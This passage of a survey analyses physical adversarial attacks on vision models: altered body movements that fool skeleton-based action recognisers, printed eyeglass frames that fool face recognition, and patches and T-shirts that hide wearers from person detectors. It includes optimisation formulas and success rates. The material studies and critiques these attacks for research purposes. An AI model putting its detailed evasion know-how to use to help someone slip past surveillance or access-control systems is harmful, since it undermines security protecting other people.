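Plausibility corresponds closely to inconspicuousness as defined for surveillance. Reproducibility draws on available transformations and robustness to preprocessing, but it also requires an attack to work despite differences between performances, since a person never repeats a kick exactly. Software attackers hardly face this problem because copying a file doesn't change it.

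The framework also explains why an attacker can rarely produce exactly the computed perturbation. If $x$ is the original list of features and $\delta$ is the change the attacker wants, the real object usually has features $x + \delta + \eta$, where $\eta$ represents the side effects of making the object valid. For example, adding one function to an app may require adding other code that the function depends on. Similarly, an actor who moves an elbow 2 cm also moves the wrist and hand unless another joint compensates, and the computed perturbation may not include those movements.

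Pierazzi and colleagues tested the practical consequences on about 170,000 Android apps. They attacked a malware detector called DREBIN and a hardened version that spreads its weight over more features, so that an attacker has to change more of them. The hardened version looked more secure when measured by the number of changed features. But the attack transplanted code from harmless apps, and each transplanted piece added many features. It evaded both detectors with every app that the researchers' tools could modify without crashing, usually within minutes. The researchers conclude that measuring the attacker's effort with a norm overestimated the strength of the defence.

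They make an exception for images and audio, where they regard the feature space and the problem space as closely related because an attacker can edit each pixel independently. Norm limits may then be a reasonable guide to what the attacker can do, but only in digital attacks. Their comparison of earlier attacks reflects part of this difference. For ordinary image attacks, a norm limit stands in for both preserved semantics and plausibility, while for printed glasses they add that the colours must be printable, the attack must tolerate head rotation, and other people must still recognise the wearer.

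### An attempt to keep the budget in the physical world

Some researchers think the field gave up on small budgets too early. In *Imperceptible Adversarial Examples in the Physical World*, Xu, Szyller and colleagues (2024) object that physical attacks often allow unlimited changes within a patch, which produces obvious or strange patterns that people can spot and defenders have built detectors to find. Xu and colleagues set out to show that a perturbation can stay within a small L-infinity budget and still work after printing and photography.

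A printer and a camera distort the image in ways that the attacker cannot easily describe mathematically. *Printability-Constrained Adversarial Decals for Near-Nadir Aerial Perception* (2026) points out that earlier printed attacks generally relied on a fixed palette of printable colours. Xu and colleagues instead printed the image, photographed the print and measured the model's error on the photograph. To decide how to adjust the digital image, they assumed that brightening a pixel in the file brightens the same pixel in the photograph. This assumption is roughly right about the direction of each change, and the standard attacks under an L-infinity budget use only the direction.

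The first experiment followed the printed-photograph test in Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio's *Adversarial examples in the physical world* (2016). Xu and colleagues printed six ImageNet photographs on an office laser printer, photographed the sheet with a handheld phone and cropped out the pictures for an image classifier. The classifier labelled five of the six unaltered prints correctly. Ordinary projected gradient descent with a budget of 4/255 reduced this to three. When the computation included the printer and camera, a budget of 4/255 reduced it to zero and a budget of 2/255 reduced it to two.

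In the second experiment, the team altered a rectangular picture standing in 20 street scenes in the driving simulator CARLA and measured how well a detector found vehicles and pedestrians. Their score, AP50, combines missed objects and false detections, and treats a detection as correct if its box overlaps the true one by at least half. AP50 fell from 43.29% with the unaltered picture to 17.12% with a budget of 4/255 and 4.22% with 8/255. At the larger budget, false detections in the background rose from 15 to 110 and missed objects from 306 to 436.

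The printed photographs are a counterexample to Nguyen and colleagues' view that imperceptible patterns usually fail in the physical world. They also show that a defender cannot rely on an ordinary printer and camera to remove small perturbations. But there are only six photographs, and some of the errors were much milder than mistaking kicking for drinking water, because the classifier confused similar classes, such as an Eskimo dog with a malamute and a hot pot with a cauldron.

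The evidence for imperceptibility is also weak. Xu and colleagues rely on the size of the budget and on sample images, and report no study with viewers. They assume that people won't notice a change with a small norm, which Sharif and colleagues had questioned. The assumption may well hold for a fixed print, since nothing in their published samples looks glaringly wrong.

Reproducibility raises larger problems. In the first experiment, the attacker controlled every pixel that the classifier received, because software used printed markers to crop out the rest of the scene. The team photographed each of its 113 prints only once, so the experiment does not show how often the same print would succeed from another angle or in different light. The simulated picture was flat, fixed in place and not worn by anyone. Xu and colleagues leave robustness to changing surroundings and patterns for three-dimensional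 objects to future work, but an actor in a wrinkled shirt would face both problems.

The closest later evidence comes from voting machines. In *Analyzing Physical Adversarial Example Threats to Machine Learning in Election Systems*, Kamal, Eada and colleagues (2026) studied models that decide whether a voter has filled in a bubble on a paper ballot. They printed and scanned 144,000 adversarial examples, covering six kinds of attack and four models. In digital tests, attacks with L2 and L-infinity budgets worked best. After printing and scanning, the best attack used an L2 budget or an L1 budget (which limits the sum of all the changes), depending on the model. The digital tests therefore did not predict which attack would work best on paper.

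The ballot test is far larger than the one with six photographs, but its conditions also favour the attacker. The ballots are flat sheets in a scanner, and the hypothetical attacker has taken over the printer that produces them. The perturbation covers a small greyscale image of one bubble, with no background outside the attacker's control, and nobody has to carry the pattern past a camera.

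## Constraints on attacks made by moving the body

An attacker who uses only body movement does not need to print or wear anything, but can only move in ways that a human body allows. Zheng and colleagues therefore replaced the usual limit on the perturbation's norm with separate limits on bone lengths, joint angles and speeds.

### Three limits on an altered movement

Each limit compares the altered action with the original recording, frame by frame. Let $B_i^\tau$ be the length of bone $i$ in frame $\tau$, measured as the distance between the joints at its ends, and let a prime mark the same quantity in the altered action. The limit on bone length is

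$$\frac{\lvert B_i'^\tau - B_i^\tau \rvert}{B_i^\tau} \leq \epsilon_L$$

with $\epsilon_L$ usually between 0.01 and 0.03. For a real body the right value would be zero. Zheng and colleagues tolerate a small difference because the NTU recordings themselves contain measurement errors.

The limit on joint angles concerns the angle between two neighbouring bones, such as the bend of an elbow. Computing that angle exactly requires the arccosine function, which becomes so steep near the end of its range that it causes large numerical errors in the search. They use an approximation instead. If one end of a bone moves a short distance and the other end stays still, the bone turns by roughly

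$$\Delta\theta \approx \frac{\lVert p' - p \rVert}{B}$$

radians, where $p$ and $p'$ are the positions of the moving joint before and after the edit and $B$ is the length of the bone. Adding up such terms for the three joints that form an angle gives an upper bound $J$ on its total change. The limit is $J \leq \epsilon_J$, with $\epsilon_J$ between 0.1 and 0.2 radians, or about 6 to 12 degrees.

For speed, let $S_m^\tau$ be the distance that joint $m$ travels between frame $\tau$ and the next frame. The limit is

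$$\frac{\lvert S_m'^\tau - S_m^\tau \rvert}{S_m^\tau} \leq \epsilon_S$$

with $\epsilon_S$ at 0.1 or below.

Zheng and colleagues warn that an action that breaks any of these limits may look suspicious or be impossible to perform. The limits do not contribute equally to imperceptibility and reproducibility.

| Limit | Imperceptibility | Reproducibility |
|---|---|---|
| Bone length, 1% to 3% | Prevents limbs from visibly stretching or flickering | Essential, because nobody can change the length of a bone |
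| Joint angle, 6 to 12 degrees | Keeps every pose close to the original | Matters only near the end of a joint's range, since most joints can turn much further |
| Speed, 10% | Prevents most trembling and jerking | Keeps the movement within reach of ordinary muscles, although an actor could easily move 20% more slowly |

The bone limit is mainly about reproducibility and the angle limit mainly about paired imperceptibility, while the speed limit contributes to both.

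The angle limit is also stricter than it looks, because the approximation adds up how far the joints have moved even if no angle has changed. If an actor stands 5 cm further to the left, every joint moves 5 cm but the pose stays the same. For a 25 cm forearm, one term of the sum is already 5/25, or 0.2, and the other terms push the total over the limit, so the limit excludes a step that anyone can take.

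The speed limit has the opposite weakness, because it ignores the direction in which a joint moves. Suppose a wrist travels in a straight line at 1 m/s, or 3.33 cm per frame at 30 frames a second, and an edit shifts it 1.5 cm sideways between consecutive frames, alternating between left and right. The distance per frame rises to $\sqrt{3.33^2 + 1.5^2} \approx 3.66$ cm, an increase of just under 10%. The wrist never strays more than 0.75 cm from its original path, so the bone lengths and angles hardly change either. This edit can pass all three limits, yet the actor would have to shake the wrist from side to side 15 times a second. For a joint at rest, a 10% limit on the change in speed permits almost no movement, although people who stand still always sway a little.

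### Weighing the limits against fooling the model

The search for an altered action has to satisfy the limits and make the model err, and these aims conflict. Zheng and colleagues first turn each limit into an excess, which is zero while the action stays within the limit and otherwise measures how far it has gone over. For bone length, the excess is

$$b_i^\tau = \max\left\{\frac{\lvert B_i'^\tau - B_i^\tau \rvert}{B_i^\tau} - \epsilon_L,\ 0\right\}$$

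With $b$, $j$ and $s$ standing for the lists of all bone, angle and speed excesses, the search tries to make the following total as small as possible:

$$\mathcal{L}(x') + \lambda \cdot b + \nu \cdot j + \omega \cdot s + \frac{\beta}{2}\left(\lVert b \rVert_2^2 + \lVert j \rVert_2^2 + \lVert s \rVert_2^2\right)$$

The first term, $\mathcal{L}(x')$, is small when the model gives the wrong answer that the attacker wants. The remaining terms penalize movements that break the limits. The weights $\lambda$, $\nu$ and $\omega$ increase for as long as the movement exceeds the limits, and $\beta$ controls both the size of the penalty and how fast the weights increase. The search first finds a movement that fools the model but breaks the limits badly. As the weights grow, the search mostly reduces the excess, and it settles after about 200 steps. The final movement is a compromise between fooling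 the model and staying within the limits, and it may still exceed them.

The table below gives the results of untargeted attacks on the HCN recogniser, using the cross-view NTU data. The bottom row is the Carlini-Wagner attack, which minimises the L2 norm and does not account for the body.

| Attack | Success rate | Bone-length error | Angle change (upper bound) | Kinetic-energy change | L2 norm |
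|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constrained, $\beta = 0.1$ | 100% | 2.64% | 7.6° | 4.52% | 0.396 |
| Constrained, $\beta = 1$ | 100% | 1.92% | 5.7° | 1.65% | 0.330 |
| Constrained, $\beta = 10$ | 92.8% | 1.50% | 4.9° | 1.25% | 0.270 |
| Carlini-Wagner | 100% | 4.67% | 13.8° | 13.0% | 0.278 |

The Carlini-Wagner attack has a smaller L2 norm than the constrained attack at $\beta = 1$, but it distorts the bones more and changes kinetic energy nearly eight times as much.

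These figures are all averages, which can hide large errors in single joints or frames. Kinetic energy is also an indirect way to check the speed limit. It grows with the square of speed, so if every joint moved 10% faster, which the limit allows, the total would rise by 21%. Neither the 13.0% for the Carlini-Wagner attack nor the 1.65% for the constrained attack is enough to determine whether any joint broke the limit.

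The conflict is much sharper in targeted attacks, where the attacker chooses in advance which wrong label the recogniser should give. In one set of tests on cross-view data, raising $\beta$ from 1 to 10 cut the success rate from 99.7% to 22.3% and the average bone-length error from 3.24% to 2.27%. The first error exceeds even the loosest of the usual bone limits, while the second is within their range. A person who wants a kick labelled "drinking water" needs a targeted attack, so the 100% success rates in the table overstate this threat. On the Kinetics data, targeted attacks on the 2s-AGCN recogniser still succeeded in 98.4% of cases at $\beta = 10$, but with an average bone-length error of 4.89%.

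Altered actions also transferred poorly to other models, even when Zheng and colleagues loosened the penalties to allow larger perturbations. With $\beta$ as low as 0.01, actions computed on one HCN model fooled a second HCN model in at most 32.6% of cases and 2s-AGCN in at most 21.8%. An attacker without access to the site's own model would therefore fail most of the time, even with more visible distortion.

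### Exact bone lengths and rendered video

*Adversarial Attack on Skeleton-based Human Action Recognition* (Liu, Akhtar and Mian, 2019) describes an attack on ST-GCN, a recogniser that treats the skeleton as a graph, with joints as nodes and bones as links. The attack keeps every bone at its exact original length. After each step of the search, a procedure called spatial skeleton realignment works outwards from the root joint. It keeps each bone's new direction but restores its original length, and moves all the joints further along the limb to match.

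Zheng and colleagues object that such a repair may undo part of the perturbation the search has just found. This loss appears to be small, and an attack on a recorded file can succeed without stretching bones. With the change to any coordinate capped at 0.012, about 3% of the skeleton's height on the scale that Liu and colleagues give, the targeted attack succeeded in more than 99% of cases on both NTU and Kinetics. The target was always the label to which the model gave the lowest probability.

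Liu and colleagues also penalise acceleration. If $p_t$ is a joint's position in frame $t$, its acceleration is

$$a_t = p_{t+1} + p_{t-1} - 2p_t$$

which is zero for a joint that moves steadily in a straight line. For the shaking wrist described above, it is 3 cm per frame squared and changes direction in every frame. The penalty would therefore count against a movement that the speed limit lets through, although a penalty only discourages such movements and does not forbid them.

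The third element is a learned plausibility check. A second neural network receives the angles between the major bones in a single frame and learns to tell real poses from altered ones, while the search tries to produce poses that it accepts as real. The check helps rule out poses that a human body cannot take, which a cap on changes in angle does not do. In a published example that altered only the legs, an unconstrained search changed bone lengths at random. Realignment fixed the lengths but left unnatural poses, and adding the learned check made the poses look realistic. All three versions fooled the recogniser, whether or not the body was plausible.

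Liu and colleagues also confined the changes to one region of the body. With a cap of 0.04, success on NTU ranged from 60.0% to 93.3% depending on the region. In one example, the model labelled a cheering person as kicking after changes to the legs alone. A more permissive variant increased the cap down the leg, from 0.01 at the hips to 0.25 at the feet. On the same scale, 0.25 is more than half the skeleton's height.

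Liu and colleagues concede that such changes are noticeable, but argue that viewers pay less attention to the legs of someone who is cheering with their arms. This gives up paired imperceptibility and relies on inconspicuousness instead. The argument is reasonable for cheering, though they did not test it on viewers. It is less helpful for kicking, because viewers will watch the legs and the actor would have to put the changes in the upper body.

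In their most ambitious experiment, they altered 240 NTU actions with the permissive variant and used computer graphics to turn the skeletons into videos of realistic people. A pose estimator called VNect then recovered 3D skeletons from the videos, and ST-GCN classified them. Accuracy was 53.3% for the unaltered actions and 38.9% for the altered ones, a difference of about 35 videos.

The recogniser normally reaches 88.3% accuracy on this kind of data, so rendering the videos and estimating the poses lowered its accuracy more than the attack did. In the example that Liu and colleagues show, the recogniser also classified a throw as "back pain" instead of the label the attack was meant to produce. Some of the perturbation still survived an imperfect pose estimator, as it would have to in a physical attack. Liu and colleagues conclude that an actor could imitate the patterns in front of a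 real camera. But the experiment used an animated figure, which follows the coordinates it receives, and did not test how closely a person could follow them.

Their attack transferred between models far more often than that of Zheng and colleagues. Actions computed on ST-GCN fooled 2s-AGCN in 88.4% of cases. Part of the gap may arise because ST-GCN and 2s-AGCN both process the skeleton as a graph, while HCN does not. Compared with later results, 88.4% seems unusually high. *TASAR* (2024) describes an attack designed to transfer between models, and its success rate averaged 35.5% across models and datasets. The same comparison included the attack from *Understanding the Robustness of Skeleton-based Action Recognition under Adversarial Attack* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2021), which uses a perceptual loss to keep its changes hard to see. That attack averaged only about 12%.

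### Changing only the bones

*Adversarial Bone Length Attack on Action Recognition* (Tanaka, Kera and Kawamoto, 2021) does the reverse of skeleton realignment, changing only bone lengths. The attack scales each bone by one factor for the whole clip, so the figure performs the original movement with slightly different proportions. For an NTU skeleton, the attacker can adjust only 24 numbers, compared with thousands when every joint can move in every frame.

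Even so, the attack fooled ST-GCN on NTU in just over 10% of cases when bones could change by up to 10%, and in more than half when they could change by up to 50%. On HDM05, a much smaller collection of motion recordings, the success rate exceeded 70% with a limit of 10% and 90% with a limit of 20%. The HDM05 success rate at the 10% limit fell by about 20 percentage points when Tanaka and colleagues also trained the model on randomly rotated skeletons, so the original training was partly responsible for the model's weakness.

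The legs were the most sensitive region. Changing the length of only the leg bones by up to 10% fooled ST-GCN in 34.1% of cases on HDM05, while changing only the head, wrists, hands or feet succeeded in less than 3%. Tanaka and colleagues explain that the same percentage change alters a long bone more in absolute terms, and that changing a bone near the root of the skeleton moves every joint beyond it.

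Making a stick figure's thighs 10% too long might well escape notice, because the figure still moves like a person and an inspector has no reason to know how long a stranger's thighs are. Tanaka and colleagues judge from sample images that the skeletons look very similar before and after the attack. However, an actor cannot reproduce this change because people cannot lengthen their thighs.

Tanaka and colleagues consider attacks that change bone lengths more realistic than attacks that move all the joints. The recogniser receives joint positions from a sensor or a pose estimator, so an error in those positions has the same effect as a real change in bone length. They think clothes that cover part of the body or a fake extension on an arm could produce such an error. They call attacks that move all the joints "almost infeasible" because the actor would need perfect coordination throughout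 the movement.

They are right that a constant error would suit a physical carrier, because a garment needs no timing and the actor could otherwise move normally. But they tested no garment and no pose estimator, and the attack computes a separate factor for each bone. A padded sleeve would have to shift the estimated elbow by the right distance and keep doing so as the actor turned and the cloth moved. Some bones may also need to appear shorter, which is probably harder to arrange than making them appear longer. The change might also be easier to notice in person, since what looks like a slightly long forearm on a stick figure would be visible to a guard at the gate as an artificial extension on someone's arm.

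### Could an actor perform the altered movement?

Zheng and colleagues say their tables, images and videos demonstrate that the perturbations are imperceptible and reproducible. The average errors in the tables are small, and the altered skeletons in the images closely resemble the originals. But no actor performed any of the movements, so the claim of reproducibility is an inference from the three limits, and that inference has several gaps.

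The most obvious constraint is that an actor cannot stretch their bones to match an attack that changes bone lengths. An error of 1.92% on a 25 cm forearm is about 5 mm. Zheng and colleagues reasonably say that sensor noise makes such errors common, so they would not make an engineer suspicious. That helps to hide the attack, but the actor cannot choose which way the sensor errs. Bone length is probably not the decisive problem, though, because the realignment method of Liu and colleagues removes the error and keeps a high success rate.

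Precision is a harder problem. The limits restrict how far the altered movement may depart from the original, but they do not show how closely an actor would have to reproduce the altered version. In the untargeted attack on HCN at $\beta = 1$, the average change in a joint angle is at most 5.7 degrees. An elbow error of 6 degrees in the wrong direction would cancel the whole change at that joint, and the perturbation involves many joints over many frames. *Towards Physical World Backdoor Attacks against Skeleton Action Recognition* similarly objects that people differ in the speed, size and precision of their movements.

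Imperceptibility therefore conflicts with reproducibility, because a smaller change is harder for an inspector to see but more likely to disappear in the ordinary variation between one kick and the next. Zheng and colleagues propose a defence that adds random noise to the joints and smooths the movement over time, which restores many of the correct labels. An actor's imprecision could plausibly have a similar effect, although it is not random noise.

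The search also computes each perturbation for one recording. The actor's next kick will start from a slightly different stance and take a slightly different time, so it needs either a new perturbation or one that works for a range of kicks. Zheng and colleagues test whether an altered action transfers to another model, but not whether the same perturbation works on another performance of the action. In the kicking example, they alter only one of the two skeletons, which is realistic because an attacker cannot direct the victim's movements. The victim's reaction will still vary, and this may also affect the recogniser's output.

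Finally, the limits leave out much of the physics of the body, such as whether the actor would keep their balance, whether a foot slides along the floor, or whether an arm passes through the chest. Chang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) argue in *Quality-Preserving Imperceptible Adversarial Attack on Skeleton-based Human Action Recognition* that staying close to an original does not make a movement natural, and they replace explicit limits with a model of natural motion learned from recordings. Such a model may produce movements that some person could make, but a particular actor would still have to reproduce one closely enough to fool the recogniser.

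### Large changes that need less precision

In *Bones of Contention*, Cao, Ye and colleagues (2025) designed one attack for attackers who intercept skeleton data on its way to the recogniser and another for people who try to fool the recogniser with their own movements.

The interceptor sees only the model's final label and has to find a working perturbation by trial and error. Cao and colleagues let bone lengths change by up to 10%, a limit taken from earlier work on bone-length attacks, while Zheng and colleagues allow only 1% to 3%. Cao and colleagues also compare the perturbation's direction in each frame with its direction in the previous frame, and where the two differ, they pull it back towards the earlier one. This addresses trembling that a speed limit can miss. On the 3D skeletons of the original NTU dataset, the attack succeeded against eight models in 88% to 100% of cases, after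 an average of 20 to 75 queries to the model. Success fell to between 19% and 31% when the attack had to produce a particular label on 2D skeletons.

An actor could not perform a 10% change in bone length, but an attacker who intercepts the skeleton data needs no actor. For that attacker, the limit on bone length only has to keep the stick figure looking natural. In two-dimensional skeletons, the limit has even less to do with anatomy, because a forearm pointing towards the camera looks short whatever its real length. A bone-length limit in a published attack is therefore evidence of reproducibility only if the limit is close to zero and the skeleton is three-dimensional.

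For attacks performed in front of the camera, Cao and colleagues used large changes of posture instead of small perturbations. They took 500 actions from NTU RGB+D 120, most of whose classes are upper-body actions, and replaced the legs with those of someone sitting, crouching, kneeling or half kneeling. A person can drink water in any of these positions, and a viewer would still recognise the action. The swap required no queries to the model and changed the recogniser's label in 5% to 37% of cases, depending on the model, with an average of about 20%.

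These perturbations are very large by any norm and would exceed the angle limit of Zheng and colleagues many times over, but they are much closer to something an actor could repeat. Almost anyone can crouch roughly, without placing each joint within a few degrees, and the exact posture seems to matter little for the overall success rate. Against the most vulnerable model, for example, the rate was between 33% and 37% for all four positions.

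The evidence still comes from edited files, in which Cao and colleagues joined the upper body from one recording to legs from elsewhere, whereas a person who really crouches also leans forward and shifts their weight. The method is no use for a kick, because the leg movement defines the action. It could apply to a punch or a throw, although punching from a kneeling position may itself attract attention. The actor also has little control over which label the model assigns. In a separate test that aimed for a chosen label, swapping limbs alone succeeded in at most 14% of cases. Without access to the model, the actor cannot know in advance which combinations of action and posture will work.

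## Constraints on attacks made with clothing, accessories and light

An actor who wears or carries the perturbation can move normally, but the pattern must still work after it is printed, folded and filmed. Researchers include these constraints when they search for a pattern, much as Zheng and colleagues included constraints on bone lengths and speeds.

### Four constraints on a printed pattern

The pattern can change only the pixels that the carrier covers. If $q$ is the pattern, and $M$ is a mask with the value 1 on the carrier and 0 everywhere else, the altered image is

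$$x' = (1 - M) \circ x + M \circ q$$

where $\circ$ means multiplying pixel by pixel. Outside the carrier the picture stays as it was. Inside, the pattern replaces it completely, and no norm budget applies.

In *Accessorize to a Crime* (2016), Sharif, Bhagavatula and colleagues let a digital perturbation cover the whole face. Every attempt to fool their face recognisers succeeded, with an average change of only 1.7 per pixel. People would probably not see such a change, but nobody could apply it to a real face. Printing and scanning a perturbation introduced an average error of 22.9 per pixel, more than 13 times the size of the change. The team therefore confined the pattern to the front of a pair of glasses, which covers about 6.5% of the face image.

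The pattern must also consist of colours that a printer can produce. Sharif and colleagues added a non-printability score to the search. If $C$ is a set of printable colours, a pixel of colour $c$ scores

$$\prod_{k \in C} \lvert c - k \rvert$$

which is zero when the printer can produce $c$ exactly. The scores of all pixels add up to the score of the pattern. The product has an odd property, because it also depends on colours that have nothing to do with the pixel. If the printer gained a new colour at a distance of 0.5 from $c$, the score would halve, even if another printable colour was already much closer. In 2019, Thys, Van Ranst and Goedemé, in *Fooling automated surveillance cameras*, counted only the distance to the nearest printable colour:

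$$\min_{k \in C} \lvert c - k \rvert$$

Either version helps with reproducibility. Neither does much for appearance, since an office printer can produce a very loud pink.

A third constraint favours smooth patterns. Total variation adds up the differences between each pixel and its neighbours below and to the right:

$$TV(q) = \sum_{i,j} \sqrt{(q_{i,j} - q_{i+1,j})^2 + (q_{i,j} - q_{i,j+1})^2}$$

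Total variation, unlike the norms, depends on where the changes are. For example, a mid-grey square of 100 by 100 pixels can be changed so that half of its pixels are black and the other half white. The total variation is about 14,000 if black and white alternate from pixel to pixel, but 100 if the left half is black and the right half white. A camera is unlikely to capture sharp differences between adjacent pixels accurately, so low total variation makes a pattern easier to reproduce. It also makes the pattern look less like visual noise, although a smooth pattern can still be garish.

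The last constraint deals with everything that varies between one appearance in front of the camera and the next. *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples* (2017) introduced expectation over transformation, which looks for a single pattern that works on average over a whole range of conditions:

$$\min_{q}\ \mathbb{E}_{t \sim T}\left[\mathcal{L}(t(x'))\right]$$

Here $T$ is the range of conditions, $t$ is one random draw from it (for example, a particular angle, distance and brightness), and $\mathcal{L}$ is small when the model makes the error the attacker wants. *A Survey on Physical Adversarial Attack in Computer Vision* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2022) lists commonly used ranges, such as rotation by up to 15 degrees in either direction and scaling to between 0.25 and 1.25 times the original size.

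An average success rate does not show how success varies between cameras. Suppose that half of a site's cameras film the actor from the front and half from the side. A pattern that always works from the front and never from the side has an average success of 50%, and so does a pattern that works half the time at every camera. An actor who needs to pass only one front-facing camera could rely on the first pattern, but the second would fail half the time. The method also gives no protection against conditions that the researchers left out of $T$.

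| Constraint | Imperceptibility | Reproducibility |
|---|---|---|
| Restricted region | Helps if the carrier is something people normally wear | Essential, because the actor cannot repaint the background |
| Printable colours | Little effect | Keeps the printed pattern close to the computed one |
| Low total variation | Removes visual noise but not bold shapes or colours | Keeps detail coarse enough for the camera |
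| Expectation over transformation | Little effect, and it may require a bolder pattern | Makes the pattern work for more than one pose, distance and light |

The region is a hard limit, but the search usually adds the printability and smoothness terms to $\mathcal{L}$ as penalties and trades them against fooling the model. A finished pattern may therefore still contain a few unprintable colours or sharp edges. All four constraints support reproducibility, but none requires the pattern to look like anything people wear.

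### Eyeglass frames

Sharif and colleagues tried to make their attack inconspicuous mainly by using an object that many people wear, glasses. The wearer can also plausibly blame a misidentification on chance.

Three of the researchers wore the printed frames in front of a camera, each trying to make the recogniser give any name but their own. Against a recogniser trained on 143 people, all three succeeded in every image. A recogniser trained on ten people misidentified two of them in 100% and 97% of images but recognised the third every time. He was the only person in its training data who wore glasses, and the researchers suspect that the recogniser associated glasses with him. When they enlarged his frames from about 6% to 10% of the image, he succeeded in 80% of images, but they acknowledge that the larger frames were more conspicuous.

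Impersonation was less dependable. Each person tried to pass as two randomly chosen targets, one for each recogniser. Four of the six attempts succeeded in between 88% and 100% of images, and the other two in only about 16%. When matches below a set confidence were rejected, as a real system might do, two attempts still worked in every image, two dropped to 75% and 48%, and the two weak ones never succeeded. In one successful attempt, a 41-year-old man was recognised as the actress Milla Jovovich, a mismatch that a guard comparing the returned photograph with the person at the gate would almost certainly notice.

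The conditions also favored the attacker. The subjects stood at a fixed distance with neutral expressions in a room without exterior windows, which resembles an indoor access gate more than a street. Sharif and colleagues did not ask any viewers whether the glasses looked odd, and say that only a study with people could determine this.

Another experiment in the same paper, on edited photographs, shows that an attack can use a smaller perturbation and yet make the person look stranger. The team tried to stop the Viola-Jones detector from finding a face. Changing only the pixels of the face worked for 19 of 20 photographs, with an average change of 16 per pixel. When the team first added accessories, including a blond wig, bright contact lenses and the black grease that athletes wear under their eyes, the attack worked for all 20 with an average change of 3. The smaller perturbation was harder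 to see, but the wig would probably attract a bystander's attention.

The same group later trained a neural network to generate the frames. *A General Framework for Adversarial Examples with Objectives* (Sharif, Bhagavatula and colleagues, 2019) reports that these frames were more robust and less conspicuous than earlier designs.

### From a cardboard patch to a T-shirt

Attacks on person detectors need a larger carrier, because the detectors use evidence from the whole body. Thys and colleagues designed a colourful square, about 40 by 40 cm, that the actor holds in front of the body on a piece of cardboard. They hardly considered its appearance. In their scenario, an intruder sneaks past a camera, and there may be no bystanders to notice the square.

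They pasted the patch digitally onto photographs of pedestrians and ran YOLOv2, a popular detector at the time. It found only 26% of the people it had found in the unaltered photographs. With a patch of random noise it still found 87%, so covering part of the body explains only a small share of the effect. They give no success rate for the printed patch and report only that it seemed to work quite well on video. The patch had to be in the right position, because the search had always placed it at the centre of the person. An actor holding a board therefore has to keep it at the right height and facing the camera while walking.

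A T-shirt solves the problem of holding the patch and is much less odd than a sheet of cardboard, but it wrinkles. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial T-shirt! Evading Person Detectors in A Physical World*, added the wrinkles to the range of conditions. They filmed people walking in a shirt printed with a checkerboard and recorded how its corners moved relative to one another. From these control points, a formula called a thin plate spline estimates how far any other point on the cloth moves. For a point $p$ with coordinates $(\phi, \psi)$, the displacement in one direction is

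$$\Delta(p) = a_0 + a_1\phi + a_2\psi + \sum_{i=1}^{n} c_i\, U(\lVert p_i - p \rVert), \qquad U(r) = r^2 \log r$$

The terms with $a_0$, $a_1$ and $a_2$ shift, stretch or tilt the whole pattern, as if it were on a stiff board. The sum bends it locally around the control points $p_i$, as happens with cloth. Expectation over transformation then averages over many recorded deformations and over changes in size, brightness and blur.

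| Pattern printed on a T-shirt | YOLOv2, filmed | Faster R-CNN, filmed |
|---|---|---|
| Made with the method of Thys and colleagues | 18% | 14% |
| Made without the cloth model | 37% | 26% |
| Made with the cloth model | 57% | 47% |

The percentages are shares of video frames in which the detector missed the wearer. Moving the design from cardboard to cloth would have made the attack nearly useless without further work, but modelling the folds recovered much of the loss. The same design reached 74% against YOLOv2 in digital tests, 17 percentage points more than in physical tests. Success was 64% indoors and 47% outdoors, and fell to 32% when the wearer sat down and covered part of the shirt.

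At a rate of 57%, the detector still found the wearer in more than four frames out of ten. At 30 frames a second, that is about 13 detections every second, which would often be enough for a tracker to keep following the person. Xu and colleagues used an ordinary garment, a T-shirt, but did not make the large multicoloured pattern on its front less conspicuous.

### Patterns that look like ordinary pictures

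Hu, Kung and colleagues (2021), in *Naturalistic Physical Adversarial Patch for Object Detectors*, restricted the pattern itself. They used a generative adversarial network, a model trained to turn lists of random numbers into realistic pictures. Instead of adjusting pixels, the search adjusts the list of numbers $z$, and the network $G$ turns it into a patch:

$$q = G(z), \qquad \lvert z_i \rvert \leq \tau \ \text{for every } i$$

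The patch may look like a dog, a penguin or a peacock. The limit $\tau$ is an L-infinity budget on the network's input $z$, not on the pixels. Pictures become less realistic as the numbers in $z$ move away from zero, so a small $\tau$ keeps the patch natural-looking however much it differs from the shirt beneath it.

This restriction weakens the attack, and the size of the loss is unusually clear because the team tested their patches and the one from Thys and colleagues on the same photographs. The scores below are average precision, which would be 100% if a patch had no effect. A lower score means a more successful attack.

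| Patch | YOLOv2 | YOLOv4 | YOLOv4-tiny | Faster R-CNN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain grey | 72.7% | 66.5% | 64.7% | 61.5% |
| Natural-looking, made for the detector in question | 12.1% | 22.6% | 8.7% | 42.5% |
| Thys and colleagues | 2.1% | 12.9% | 3.3% | 39.4% |

The garish patch by Thys and colleagues was more effective against every detector than the natural-looking patches by Hu and colleagues. The loss of effectiveness from looking natural is even larger than this comparison shows, because Hu and colleagues made a separate patch for each detector, while Thys and colleagues designed theirs only for YOLOv2. But in a small survey, 67% and 75% of participants called two of the new patches natural, compared with only 8% for the older one.

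Hu and colleagues consider the trade-off inevitable. Detectors learn from enormous numbers of photographs to ignore the pictures and patterns that normally appear on clothes. The more a patch resembles these, the closer it comes to what they already ignore.

The patch's size affected the attack's success even more than its style. When its size relative to the person fell from 0.3 to 0.2, the detector's average precision rose from about 2% to 17%, and at 0.1 it was 75%. The patch therefore has to be a large print across the chest rather than a discreet badge. Such prints are common on T-shirts but would look out of place under a suit jacket.

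The restriction also conflicts with reproducibility. Against YOLOv4-tiny, the standard patch gave an average precision of 8.7% when it faced the camera squarely. The figure rose to 63% when the team tested the patch with all their simulated distortions, including creases, blur and partial covering. Including the same distortions in the search reduced it only to 60%, the same as for a plain white patch tested without distortions. They suspect that the network's range of pictures is too narrow to contain one that works under all the distortions at once. The patch worked better in milder conditions. On video, with the patch printed on a shirt and the wearer about two metres from the camera, the detector found the wearer in 24% of cases in a laboratory and 44% on a balcony.

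Later work tried to avoid this trade-off. In *Diffusion to Confusion*, Lin, Chu and colleagues (2023) argued that earlier methods rarely achieved both stealth and strong performance without laborious tuning, and replaced the network with a diffusion model, a newer kind of image generator. *Natural Adversarial Patch Generation Method Based on Latent Diffusion Model* (2023) took a similar approach and reports more natural-looking patches with competitive success. *DAP* (2023) returned to adjusting pixels directly, aiming to keep a natural look while coping better with movement and other changing conditions. Better image generators can make a more convincing dog, but the reason Hu and colleagues gave for the trade-off still applies, because newer detectors have also learned to ignore dogs on T-shirts.

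### Light and heat that people do not see

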